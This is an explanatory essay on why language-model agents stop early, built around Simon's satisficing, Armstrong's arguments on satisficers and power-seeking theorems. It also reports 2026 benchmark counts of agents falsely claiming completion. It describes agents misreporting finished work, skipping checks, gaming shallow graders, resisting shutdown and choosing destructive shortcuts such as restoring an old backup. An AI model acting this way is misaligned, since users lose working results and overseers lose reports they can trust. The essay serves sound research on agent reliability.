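# Do AI agents that stop early settle for good enough? The evidence from premature stopping and false completion claims

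## How an agent's run ends, and what satisficing means

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again until the run ends. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. People use agents for programming, research and office work, and a common complaint is that they stop too soon. The agent does part of the job, skips the check that would have shown what was missing, and reports that the task is complete.

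One explanation is that agents *satisfice*, meaning they stop at the first result that looks good enough and do not look for the best one. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organizations make decisions. Other explanations make different predictions. To test them against each other, we first need to be clear about how a run ends and what Simon meant by satisficing.

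### The loop and its exits

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts an agent with a process, the unit in which an operating system runs a program. A process executes instructions that somebody wrote beforehand, while an agent pursues a goal and chooses its actions as it goes, based on its instruction, its observations so far and the tools available. A process can exit, and the operating system can kill it, but in that framework termination is "never a decision to be weighed". For an agent, stopping is something close to a decision, because at every step the model produces either another action or an ending, and no programmer fixed in advance which it would be.

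OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how a run ends in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model, usually called the harness, supplies tools, memory and limits, and controls when the model is called again. On each call, the model either requests a tool, for instance to edit a file or run a command, or writes a message to the user. After a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A message to the user ends the loop and returns control to the user.

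In this design, the message that reports on the work also ends the run. OpenAI notes that this message may be a follow-up question rather than an answer. A model that writes a progress note without requesting a tool has therefore stopped, even if the note doesn't claim that the work is done. Other harnesses offer an explicit "submit" action, which makes the ending more deliberate but still leaves the model to decide when to stop.

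A run can also end because the budget runs out. Harnesses cap the number of steps, the amount of text the model may produce, the time or the money. At the cap, the harness stops calling the model, perhaps halfway through an edit. As to the agent's standard for "done", such an ending is evidence only that the agent had not yet declared the work complete. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates stopping early from running out of budget in its catalogue of 36 things that go wrong in agent workflows, listing "Stopping Too Early" under the flow of the task and "Token Limit Exceeded" under the model.

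Finally, an outside check can end the run. The harness may run a test suite after every edit and close the run once everything passes. A monitoring program may halt an agent that issues a forbidden command, or a person may press stop. Some harnesses instead use a check to keep the run going when the agent tries to end it. In all these arrangements, someone other than the model sets all or part of the standard for "done".

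Only runs that the agent chose to end are direct evidence of when agents stop on their own. A log that records only "run over, task incomplete" doesn't distinguish between the three ways a run can end, so a count of failures from that log is poor evidence that agents settle for too little.

### One bug in three files

Suppose a small shop's software prints dates with the day and month swapped. The bug is in three files, which handle invoices, payment reminders and the accountant's export. The owner asks an agent to fix all three, and the harness allows fifty steps. The agent opens the invoice file, corrects a line, runs the invoice test, sees it pass and, after six steps, reports that the date bug is fixed. The other two files also have tests, and both fail when the owner runs them the next morning.

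Several faults occur together in this run. It helps to distinguish them because researchers measure them separately and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The agent made a *premature stop*, meaning it ended the run by its own choice while required work was open and budget remained. If the harness had cut the agent off at step six, the same two files would still print the wrong dates, but the stop would not count as premature because the agent would not have chosen it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on locating the step at which an agent's run went wrong, instead defines premature termination as stopping before the task is complete, with no condition about budget.

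The agent also *skipped verification*, meaning it did not check the result against the requirement before the run ended. It did run a test, but that test covered only a third of what the owner had asked for. Verification and completion can each happen without the other. An agent might repair all three files correctly but test none of them, leaving the owner with working software and no grounds for trusting it. Another might run all three tests, see two fail and end the run anyway. The second case is more puzzling because a lack of information can't explain the early stop.

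The closing message was a *false completion claim*, meaning that the agent reported success although an independent check shows that the task is not done. Papers also call this false success, overclaim or false report. The term describes only the mismatch between report and result. Showing that the agent lied would require further evidence about what the model represented as true when it wrote the message. If the agent had written that the invoices now work and the other two files still need repair, the stop would have been just as premature, but the owner would have lost a minute instead of a morning. An agent can also make a false claim without stopping early, for instance by working until step fifty and then reporting that it repaired three files when it repaired two.

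An *honest failure* is a run in which the agent fails and admits it. Suppose the agent's tools cannot edit the export file's format. The agent repairs the other two files, tries the export file, and reports that it could not change it. This may still be a premature stop if the agent gave up after one attempt with thirty-five steps left. A benchmark that scores only the final state of the code gives this run the same zero as the original run, although the owner would much prefer this one.

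Lastly, an agent can *carry on after reaching the goal*. All three tests pass at step fifteen, but the agent goes on to reformat the files, swap the date library for another and rewrite a test. Bi and colleagues call this a "termination miss" and class it with premature termination as a failure of control flow. They separate it from step loops, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without reason. The distinction is useful because an agent stuck in a loop and an agent seeking a better result can both continue past the goal, but only the second resembles a maximizer. None of their ten categories is specifically for false closing reports.

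### Simon's stopping rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) set out to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the available actions, can work out what follows from each, and ranks all outcomes on a single scale. In the standard version with probabilities, V(s) is the value of an outcome s and Pₐ(s) is the probability that action a leads to it. Maximizing means choosing the action with the largest sum of V(s) × Pₐ(s) over all outcomes. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do these computations, or can do them, in choices of any complexity.

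Simon's substitute is far less demanding. V(s) takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A house seller, for example, may consider $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller takes the first that reaches $15,000. Simon called this threshold the *aspiration level*, a term he borrowed from psychology. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turns the idea into an algorithm for simulated managers, reducing it to sequential search, an aspiration level, and a rule that search stops at the first option to meet that level.

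The 1955 paper uses the term "satisfactory" alternatives. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" in a companion paper in 1956, where he argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. He gave his shortest definition in his Nobel lecture of December 1978: the decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, and stops searching as soon as he finds one that meets it.

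Satisficing still requires checking that a choice is good enough, as the chess example in Simon's 1955 paper shows. A player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position. The player picks a candidate, works through the opponent's replies, and tries another candidate if any reply spoils the win. A move that passes this test is good enough, whether or not it is the best. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100, because the procedure doesn't require exploring most variations or ranking winning moves against each other.

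In the bug example, a satisficer whose aspiration level was "three files that print dates correctly" would have repaired three files, run three tests and stopped there, without polishing anything. The agent stopped well short of that. It may have had a lower aspiration level, such as "a test passes", but calling it a satisficer requires evidence for that level apart from the stop itself. If we can choose any standard, we can call any agent a satisficer wherever it stops. Satisficing is also easy to confuse with replacing a broad goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement can be observed, which Simon's Nobel lecture lists as a separate way of coping with limited knowledge and computing power. Aiming for one passing test instead of working software looks much like this kind of replacement.

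Aspiration levels also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. In the long run, this ensures that the searcher finds something acceptable. The searcher can also widen the set of options instead of lowering its aspiration level, and Simon remarks that more persistent organisms rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their aspirations. An agent that cannot edit the export file might settle for two files out of three, or it might look for another way to edit the file. Both responses are compatible with satisficing, so knowing that an agent satisfices is not enough to predict that it will quit early.

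### Why a maximizer stops too

Stopping does not distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer, because a maximizer also stops if it accounts for what it loses by continuing. Simon works out an example in the appendix to the 1955 paper. A seller who knows the probability of every offer on every future day can compute the best acceptance price for today. That price equals what the seller can expect to get on average after turning down today's offers and choosing well from then on.

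For example, suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and must take the third day's offer if they have turned down the first two. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time the second offer is above that amount, averaging $17,500, and half the time the seller waits for the third offer, worth $15,000 on average. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept anything above $16,250.

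To an observer, this seller behaves exactly like a satisficer, accepting the first offer above a threshold. But the two set their thresholds differently. The maximizer derives it from the whole distribution of future offers, so it shifts whenever the odds or the deadline change. Simon's more "bumbling" seller, who lacks that information, starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts. The economist George Stigler later built a general theory of search on the maximizing version, in which the buyer of a used car keeps looking until another visit costs more than it is likely to save. Simon replied that the searcher would then have to estimate the costs and returns of searching, in a situation already too complex for full calculation. He also conceded that in long-run equilibrium, an aspiration level that adapts to experience might lead to the same choices as optimizing with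 search costs included.

The bug example is ambiguous in the same way, because a single early stop doesn't show whether the agent was maximizing or satisficing. An agent that maximized the number of correct files, with forty-four steps left and no penalty for using them, would have gone on to the reminders and the export. But a maximizer would have stopped where this agent did if each further step carried a large enough penalty, or if its objective gave no credit for the other two files.

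### What hangs on the answer

A common argument for catastrophic risk from AI starts from systems that push an objective to extremes. If a very capable system maximizes an objective that leaves out something people care about, it will sacrifice that thing for any further gain, however slight. It will also tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both raise its expected score. An agent that repairs one file in three and declares the job finished does not behave this way. If such agents are satisficers, the argument may assume the wrong kind of system, and their early stopping would be reassuring about catastrophic risk. That reassurance has weak points even before one looks at the data, because the argument concerns systems more capable than the ones that now quit early, and because a satisficer has no built-in aversion to drastic means. Under Simon's rule, it takes the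 first option that meets its threshold, even if that option is terrible by some standard the threshold omits.

Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether agents that stop early are satisficing in Simon's sense, which means searching until they find an option that meets their standard and then stopping. The second is whether agents still stop early as they become more capable, or instead pursue outcomes harder.

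## What different explanations of early stopping predict

The shop's agent repaired one of three files, ran one test and reported that the date bug was fixed. Satisficing is one of several possible explanations, and the log could look the same under all of them. To choose between them, we have to compare what each predicts when something about the task changes.

### Five explanations for one run

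The agent may have stopped because it met its aspiration level. If its standard was "a test passes", the search ended when the invoice test passed. The other two files make no difference on this explanation, because the standard didn't cover them.

The agent may instead have wrongly believed it was done. Perhaps it assumed that all three files call the same date function, so one correction would fix them all. In that case, its standard could have been as high as the owner's.

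A less innocent possibility is that the agent was maximizing a grader's approval minus the effort of getting it. A grader is whatever scores the agent's work, such as a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a person. If the grader reads the closing message and looks at one test, repairing two more files barely improves the agent's score. Researchers call it *reward seeking* when a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Language models don't get tired, so effort matters to an agent only if something discourages extra steps, such as a penalty for long runs during training, an instruction to be quick, or the risk that another edit will break something that now works.

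The agent may also have been unable to find the next step. It might have searched for the reminder code under the wrong name, found nothing and had no other ideas. This would explain the stop but not the false claim that followed, since the agent could have reported that it was stuck.

Finally, the agent may have stopped out of learned habit, without pursuing any stable goal. Language models learn to continue text, and in records of programming work a passing test often comes shortly before a summary. A model that has learned this pattern may write the summary whenever it sees a passing test. We can't infer a standard for "good enough" from where such an agent stops, because a differently worded test result might have led it to stop somewhere else.

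More than one of these explanations can be true of the same run. An agent's aspiration level or pursuit of approval determines what it does given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Evidence that an agent was mistaken therefore doesn't rule out satisficing.

### The two stopping rules

Let q be the agent's estimate of the quality of its current result, such as the probability that the software works. A satisficer with aspiration level A stops when q ≥ A. This rule doesn't depend on how much effort further work would take or how much it might improve the result.

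A cost-sensitive maximizer compares its current quality, q, with q′, the quality it expects after more work. If c is the effort of that work, measured in the same units as quality, the agent stops when q′ − q < c. It has no fixed quality threshold, so it stops at 0.20 if nothing it can do would help, but continues at 0.99 if a further gain takes little enough effort.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) illustrates the maximizer's rule with an urn of numbered balls. A player draws balls one at a time, puts each one back and keeps track of the highest number so far. If F is the chance that a single draw gives v or less, the chance that m draws all give v or less is F to the power m, which shrinks as m grows. More draws therefore tend to raise the highest number, but each adds less on average than the one before. In the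 paper's example, the numbers run from 1 to 10 and each draw takes 0.02 off the player's payoff. The player does best to stop after about 35 draws, when another draw would raise the highest number by no more than 0.02 on average.

Simon objected that Stigler's searcher would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching, and the same objection applies to this rule. Ortega and Braun avoid this problem by assuming that the agent doesn't reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer can describe its choices as a trade-off between quality and resources used.

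The same could be true of a language model. If developers penalized long runs in training, the model might stop at roughly the point where further steps were no longer worth the penalty, without weighing that trade-off. While conditions stayed as they were in training, it would look like a cost-sensitive maximizer. If the trade-off changed, it would still stop at the old point, as the habit explanation predicts.

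Some authors use the word "satisficing" for the maximizer's rule. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) proposes coordinating many agents through prices, with each agent stopping its search once its marginal gain no longer exceeds its marginal computing cost. Grassi calls this a satisficing rule, but in the terms used here, such an agent is a maximizer that takes the computing cost of its search into account.

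### High levels and endless search

How long a satisficer searches depends on the level it counts as good enough. Researchers have worked out the consequences for the multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) describes the standard satisficing policy, in which the player chooses at random until some machine's average payout is above the level, then keeps playing that machine. If the level lies between the payouts of the best and second-best machines, only the best machine is good enough, and the satisficer ends up playing the same machine as a maximizer would.

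They also study a variant that subtracts the level from each machine's average payout and multiplies the result by the number of times the player has tried that machine. The player picks the machine with the highest score. Suppose one machine has an average payout of 0.4 over seven plays and another has 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.7, neither is good enough. The scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the player tries the less familiar machine. With a level of 0.3, both are good enough. The scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the player stays with the familiar machine even though the other has the better average. Lowering the level therefore makes the player settle instead of explore, even though the player knows no more or less about the machines.

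*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) used the same scoring rule and found that the search never settles if no machine can reach the level. In the simulations, adjusting the level based on results reduced the player's total loss, measured against the payout from always choosing the best machine.

A satisficing agent may quit after six steps, work until the harness cuts it off because no result meets its standard, or lower its standard after several tries and accept partial work. The last case is easy to confuse with being stuck, because in both the agent gives up after a series of failures. The difference is that only the satisficing agent has a result that meets its current standard.

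### A worked example

Suppose an agent has finished an edit and could now run a full check and repair any problems it finds. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Running the check subtracts 0.10 from the payoff but raises the true chance of success from 0.70 to 0.95. An agent that knew these numbers and wanted the work to succeed would run the check, because the expected gain of 0.25 is larger than the 0.10 it gives up. Three other kinds of agent would skip it.

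One agent is a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.65. It correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.70 and stops because that is above its aspiration level.

Another agent is an overconfident maximizer. It estimates its chance of success at 0.96 and expects the check to raise this to 0.98. The gain of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.10 penalty for checking, so this agent also stops.

The remaining agent maximizes approval from a shallow grader. It expects a 0.93 probability of approval if it stops now and 0.95 if it runs the check first. The gain is again 0.02, so the agent stops.

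Suppose someone tells each agent that the true chance of success is 0.70. The satisficer already knew this, so its choice doesn't change. The approval maximizer's choice doesn't change either, because the grader is just as likely to approve its work as before. The overconfident maximizer now expects the check to add at least 0.25, so it runs the check.

Suppose instead that all beliefs stay uncorrected but the penalty for running the check falls to 0.01. Both maximizers now run it, because a gain of 0.02 exceeds the penalty, but the satisficer still stops.

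| Agent | Check costs 0.10 | Check costs 0.10, agent told the true 0.70 | Check costs 0.01, beliefs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with level 0.65 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Overconfident maximizer | Stops | Goes on | Goes on |
| Maximizer of a shallow grader's approval | Stops | Stops | Goes on |

Either change alone leaves two of the agents indistinguishable, but the two together separate all three. A fourth agent, a satisficer with a level of 0.90 that wrongly believes it is at 0.96, helps clarify what each change tests. It stops at first and still stops if only the cost falls, but it continues if it learns the truth. Telling an agent the truth therefore tests its belief, while cutting the cost tests its rule. If an agent resumes work after getting accurate information, a false belief was holding it back, but it may or may not be a satisficer.

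Varying the effort a check takes can't distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer if the agent is certain it has succeeded. A maximizer that puts its chance of success at 1.00 expects no benefit from a check, so it skips the check if it takes any effort at all, just as a satisficer would.

Simon's account of how aspiration levels move creates more difficulty for this test. He let the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, and a check that takes little effort makes good results easier to find. If the satisficer's level rose from 0.65 to 0.75, its estimate of 0.70 would no longer be enough. It would run the check, as the two maximizers do, so reducing the effort of checking would no longer distinguish it from them.

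Timing may still distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer. In Simon's 1955 model, the aspiration level at any moment depends on earlier levels and earlier results. A satisficer should therefore raise its level only after some easy successes, whereas a maximizer should respond as soon as it learns the new price. Many agents start each run with no memory of the last one, so their relevant history is only the current run so far. An experimenter could announce the lower price at the start of some runs and, in others, let the agent discover it over a series of small checks. If the announcement alone changes when the agent stops, that favours the maximizer's rule.

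### Predictions for five changes

The same reasoning applies to all five explanations and to changes researchers can make in practice. They can raise the budget, tell the agent how much progress it has actually made, give it a known route to the goal, have a grader check the work more thoroughly, or use a stronger model.

| Explanation | More budget | True progress information | Known route | Deeper grader | Stronger model |
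|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has met its aspiration level | No change | Goes on only if the true result is below its level | No change at first, but easy success may raise the level | No change, unless its level is "the grader passes it" | Meets its level with less work, and the level may rise |
| It wrongly believes it is done | No change | Goes on | Goes on if the route shows a step it has missed | Goes on only if it sees the grader's result during the run | Stops early less often, if it judges its own work better |
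| It maximizes approval net of effort | No change, unless it was saving scarce steps | No change if the grader can't see the difference | Goes on if the route makes extra approval cheap enough | Goes on if it knows about the change | Fits its work more closely to what the grader checks |
| It can't find the next step | A few more attempts at most | Little change in the work, perhaps a more honest report | Goes on | No change | Stops early less often |
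| It repeats a habit of closing | No change | Depends on the wording | Goes on if it has learned to work through lists | No change until retraining | No clear prediction |

Raising the budget is a weak test of why an agent stops early, because a premature stop by definition leaves budget unused. If an agent does work longer under a higher limit, the most likely reason is that it knew the limit and was rationing its steps, which makes the maximizer's rule more plausible.

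If an experimenter secretly replaces a grader's shallow test suite with a thorough one, scores will fall, but no explanation predicts any change in how long the agent works. The approval explanation makes a distinctive prediction only if the agent has learned about the new tests, from its instructions or through training.

An agent's response to true progress information is hard to interpret. Suppose the shop's agent gets a message that the reminder and export tests still fail. The message corrects a false belief, but it also gives a stuck agent its next two steps. It suggests that somebody is checking, which matters to an agent that wants approval, and it changes the text before the next output, which may be enough to break a habit. An agent that resumes work after this message could fit four of the five explanations, and a satisficer whose good-enough level is above its true result would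 also resume. A message would be easier to interpret if it gave only a number, such as a 70% chance that the work is correct, and made clear that the grader will never see the difference.

The column for stronger models shows what each explanation predicts about whether early stopping will last. If agents stop because they are mistaken or stuck, greater ability should reduce the problem. A stronger model that maximizes approval might work out more exactly what each grader checks, and so stop early less often under a thorough grader but just as often under a shallow one. If agents satisfice, early stopping could still decline from one generation of models to the next, because a strong model finds good results easily and, under Simon's principle, that should raise the level it accepts as good enough.

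No single one of these comparisons is enough to identify a satisficer. The agent's threshold for "good enough" isn't visible, so researchers would have to estimate it from one set of runs, then use it to predict where the agent stops in another set where the effort of continuing and the possible gains are different. If the stopping point changes with the effort required, the agent is behaving more like a maximizer. If it changes with the wording of the test output, habit is the better explanation.

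### Limited effort and limited outcomes

If the evidence showed that agents satisfice, we would learn something about how long they search, but much less about how drastic their actions are.

If the shop keeps old copies of its software and last year's copy prints every date correctly, the agent can restore that copy with one command. All three tests then pass, but the running system loses a year of other changes. A satisficer whose level is "three files that print dates correctly" would accept this option if it came to mind first, and would cause a great deal of damage with very little effort.

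An agent can also put unlimited effort into a modest goal. An agent trying to maximize the probability that exactly three files are right, and that nothing else changed, might run the same tests ten thousand times to remove any remaining doubt.

Simon's rule limits the search but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Simon pointed out that when several chess moves lead to a forced mate, it is very hard to predict which one a player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine the moves. The choice hardly matters in chess, since any of those moves wins, but when an agent can delete files or send messages, two options that both meet its standard may have very different side effects.

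### Armstrong's argument

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim. Armstrong considers an agent that can modify itself and is content once its expected utility reaches some level. For example, its utility might be the number of paperclips it makes, and the level might be 9. A 90% chance of making 10 paperclips would then be enough. The agent wouldn't need to turn the universe into paperclips or keep recounting the ones it has.

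Armstrong compares a world containing an agent that maximizes this utility with one containing an otherwise equivalent agent that satisfices. Expected utility is at least as high in the first, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. A satisficer can therefore often meet its level by turning itself into a maximizer. If the direct plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, this may be the simplest way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules against such moves, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

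The weak point is the step from "at least as good" to "want", because a satisficer doesn't care about doing better than the level it requires. One commenter asked why a satisficer would change if remaining one already gave it enough. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer meets the requirement, while remaining a satisficer may not.

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer can reach its level only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose level is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her level, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 on average. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9 on average.

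The example works because her level lies in a narrow range. At 8.5 she would have no reason to change, and at 9.5 no strategy would be good enough. The pressure to change comes from a demanding level that ordinary satisficing can't reach, so the case doesn't show that every satisficer is drawn towards maximizing.

Commenters also pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, including a commitment to refuse the 9. Armstrong thought this strengthened his point, because such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. Another reply was that it would do so only where reaching the level requires it, and that where several strategies are good enough, it could still choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

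Another objection concerns the definition. Armstrong's agent caps its expected utility, so it would be satisfied with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. One commenter proposed capping the outcome instead, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. That agent would reject the gamble and make nine. But it is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it has a reason to keep checking its nine paperclips as long as checking raises the probability that they are all there. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that the remaining dispute was about words.

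By 2015 Armstrong had come to see self-modification as the lesser problem. He wrote that the main difficulty is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that can meet its goal by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, but its goal would also allow it to rewrite itself as a maximizer, or to send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as it pressed the button too. Nothing in a satisficer's design specifies a minimum, although people expect it to do only the minimum required.

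*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), a later Armstrong post, states the asymmetry mathematically. If policy p has higher expected utility than policy q, then p meets any threshold that q meets. A satisficer can therefore always choose what a maximizer would choose, but a maximizer can't choose an option that is merely good enough.

This claim is weaker than the one in the title of Armstrong's 2011 post, and much harder to dispute. It establishes what satisficing permits, but does not establish how often a satisficer would do it. One commenter on the post thought that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, since the attempt would provoke opposition, and would prefer modest requests that people are likely to grant. That is a reasonable guess about many situations, but it depends on the opposition rather than the stopping rule. Another commenter worried that the easiest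 way for a satisficer to reach its target level may be to build something that gathers resources, and that this creation may continue after the satisficer has stopped.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing the goal can redirect it towards other outcomes. By counting goals, they prove that, in the settings they study, retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power, meaning to stay active and keep options open. Turner's post about the work, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among the designs that the theorems cover. For the proof, a satisficer is an agent that picks at random among the options above its threshold.

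Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about either of two others. Its goal assigns the values 10, 3 and 1 to the three outcomes in some order, and its threshold for good enough is 5. In two of the six possible orders, only the outcome of being switched off is good enough. In the other four, the agent has to stay on to reach a good enough outcome. A maximizer would make the same choices, so satisficing doesn't change the count.

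However, the count gives every ordering of values equal weight, and developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the kind of convergence on power that arguments for existential risk require. The theorems do undermine the idea that a threshold alone protects us, but they don't show how likely a particular trained agent is to resist being switched off.

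### Designs that limit the outcome

Some proposals try to limit the outcome directly, for example by making overshooting a failure too. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong considers an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range, such as 4 to 6. If the plan with the highest expected utility scores 10, the agent can't simply choose it, but it can carry out that plan with probability one half and otherwise do something worthless, which gives an expected utility of 5. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a research programme, starts from a similar goal, that the expected value of some variable should equal a target.

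Another approach is to set more than one level. Simon allowed for this in 1955, giving the example of someone who accepts a job only if its salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige are all good enough. The shop's owner could likewise require that the dates are right, no other file changes and no data disappears. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post argued that the more things a satisficer has to keep at an acceptable level, the harder it becomes to ruin the things that nobody listed. Armstrong replied that a satisficer with many goals is formally the same as a satisficer with one, since we can define a single utility as the smallest margin by which any goal exceeds its level. He is right about the form, but the owner needs the list to include the things worth protecting, and a longer list is more likely to.

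Limiting what the agent is willing to learn would be a poor substitute. In the 2011 discussion, Armstrong considered requiring a satisficer that had reached its threshold never to let its expected utility fall below it again. Such an agent could comply by avoiding new information, since its estimate would then never drop. Similarly, an agent that must remain confident in its work has a reason to avoid tests that could show it to be wrong.

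### Early stopping as reassurance

Whether early stopping is reassuring depends on why it happens. If agents stop because they are mistaken or stuck, they lack information or skill, and developers are working to fix that. If they stop because they maximize a grader's approval, they are already maximizers, and their restraint on a task depends on what the grader happens to reward. If they stop out of a habit of wrapping up tasks, that habit might keep them from going too far, but only in situations like those where they learned it.

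Satisficing is a more useful explanation because of the role it gives to search order, not because of the threshold. When an agent stops at its first acceptable option, the outcome depends on which options it considers first. A language model has learned from records of how people do things, so its first ideas for repairing a date bug are likely to be ordinary ones. On an easy task, an ordinary idea works, so the agent stops searching.

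When a task is too hard for familiar methods, Simon's satisficer can lower its standard for what is good enough, or keep that standard and search for options it hadn't considered. If it widens the search, it will still take the first option that works, but its behaviour will be harder to predict because it is no longer using familiar methods. We can learn little about which response agents would choose from seeing them stop early on tasks they could have finished. We would need to observe them on tasks where no familiar method is good enough.

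## Benchmarks that check the agent's closing claim against the real result

Most benchmarks for agents score only the final state of the work, so they can't distinguish false completion claims from failures the agent admitted. To count false claims, researchers need to compare what the agent reported in each run with what it did. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison. They show how common false claims are under particular conditions, and some of their details also bear on why agents stop.

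### Customer-service agents

The largest count comes from simulated customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline, shop or telecoms customer. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and cover eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required, so the agent's description of its work doesn't affect the score. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed. In a typical false claim, an airline agent tells the customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

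To sort the failures, Advani searched each closing message for two lists of phrases. The first list covers claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second covers admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counted as a false completion claim if its closing message contained phrases from only the first list, as an honest failure if it contained phrases from only the second, and as ambiguous if it contained phrases from both or neither. There were 616 false claims (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous runs (21%).

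Phrase lists are crude, so Advani compared their results with human labels for 200 failed runs, half from the false claims and half from the honest failures. The two agreed in 91.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. In most of the 17 disagreements, the human label was "ambiguous." GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed with the human labels in only 83.5% of cases.

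The labels can still mislead, because the score covers the whole task while a closing message may describe only part of it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a change of address, and the agent only changes the address. The message "Your address has been updated" is true, but it counts as a false claim because it contains a completion phrase and the run failed. The human check covered full records, which limits how many such cases there can be. The honest group also includes agents that ask "shall I proceed?" and never act, even though they haven't admitted anything.

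The 616 runs can't all be counted as premature stops either, because Advani recorded what the agent claimed but not how much of its budget was left at the time.

### A customer who can check

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where Advani found 15 false claims among 442 failures. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent can change the company's records. In the telecoms tasks, which include repairing a customer's device, the simulated customer can also act and can check the result independently.

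This might help because a customer whose phone still has no signal can object before the agent closes the case. The objection would correct an agent that mistakenly believed the problem was fixed, and it would also show an agent seeking approval that a false claim won't work.

Advani still treats the difference as an observation, not as proof of cause. Telecoms is the only domain in the data where the customer has this power, there are only 15 cases, and the domain differs from the others in other ways too. For example, an agent that can't repair a phone may have a more obvious reason to hand the customer to a human, and Advani labelled 79% of telecoms failures honest.

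The choice of phrases is less likely to explain the low telecoms share. Several phrases concern refunds, orders and bookings, so they may miss claims about repaired phones. But a missed claim would usually be classed as ambiguous, and only 18% of telecoms failures were. Even if all of those runs had ended in a false claim, the telecoms share would be about 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

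### Differences between models

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at roughly 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at about 40–50%.

Part of this spread could come from which domains each model failed in. Suppose two models each make false claims in 47% of their shop failures and 3% of their telecoms failures. If nine-tenths of one model's failures are in the shop, its overall share is 43%. If only three-tenths of the other's are, its share is 16%. But the mix of domains alone can't produce Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 79%, which is far above the average in all three domains. That model must have made false claims unusually often in at least one of them.

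This model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Advani read the reasoning in its false claims and found that the model mostly argued that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. These passages averaged 1,274 characters, against 486 for other models. That difference doesn't show that longer reasoning causes false claims, since this model may also write at length when it succeeds. If the written reasoning reflects why the model stopped, its content fits a mistaken belief better than a deliberate decision to accept partial work.

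### The same pattern in older coding agents

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents work by writing code, and they record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Automated tests then check what changed in the apps. This version needs no phrase list, so it avoids the main weakness of the customer-service labels.

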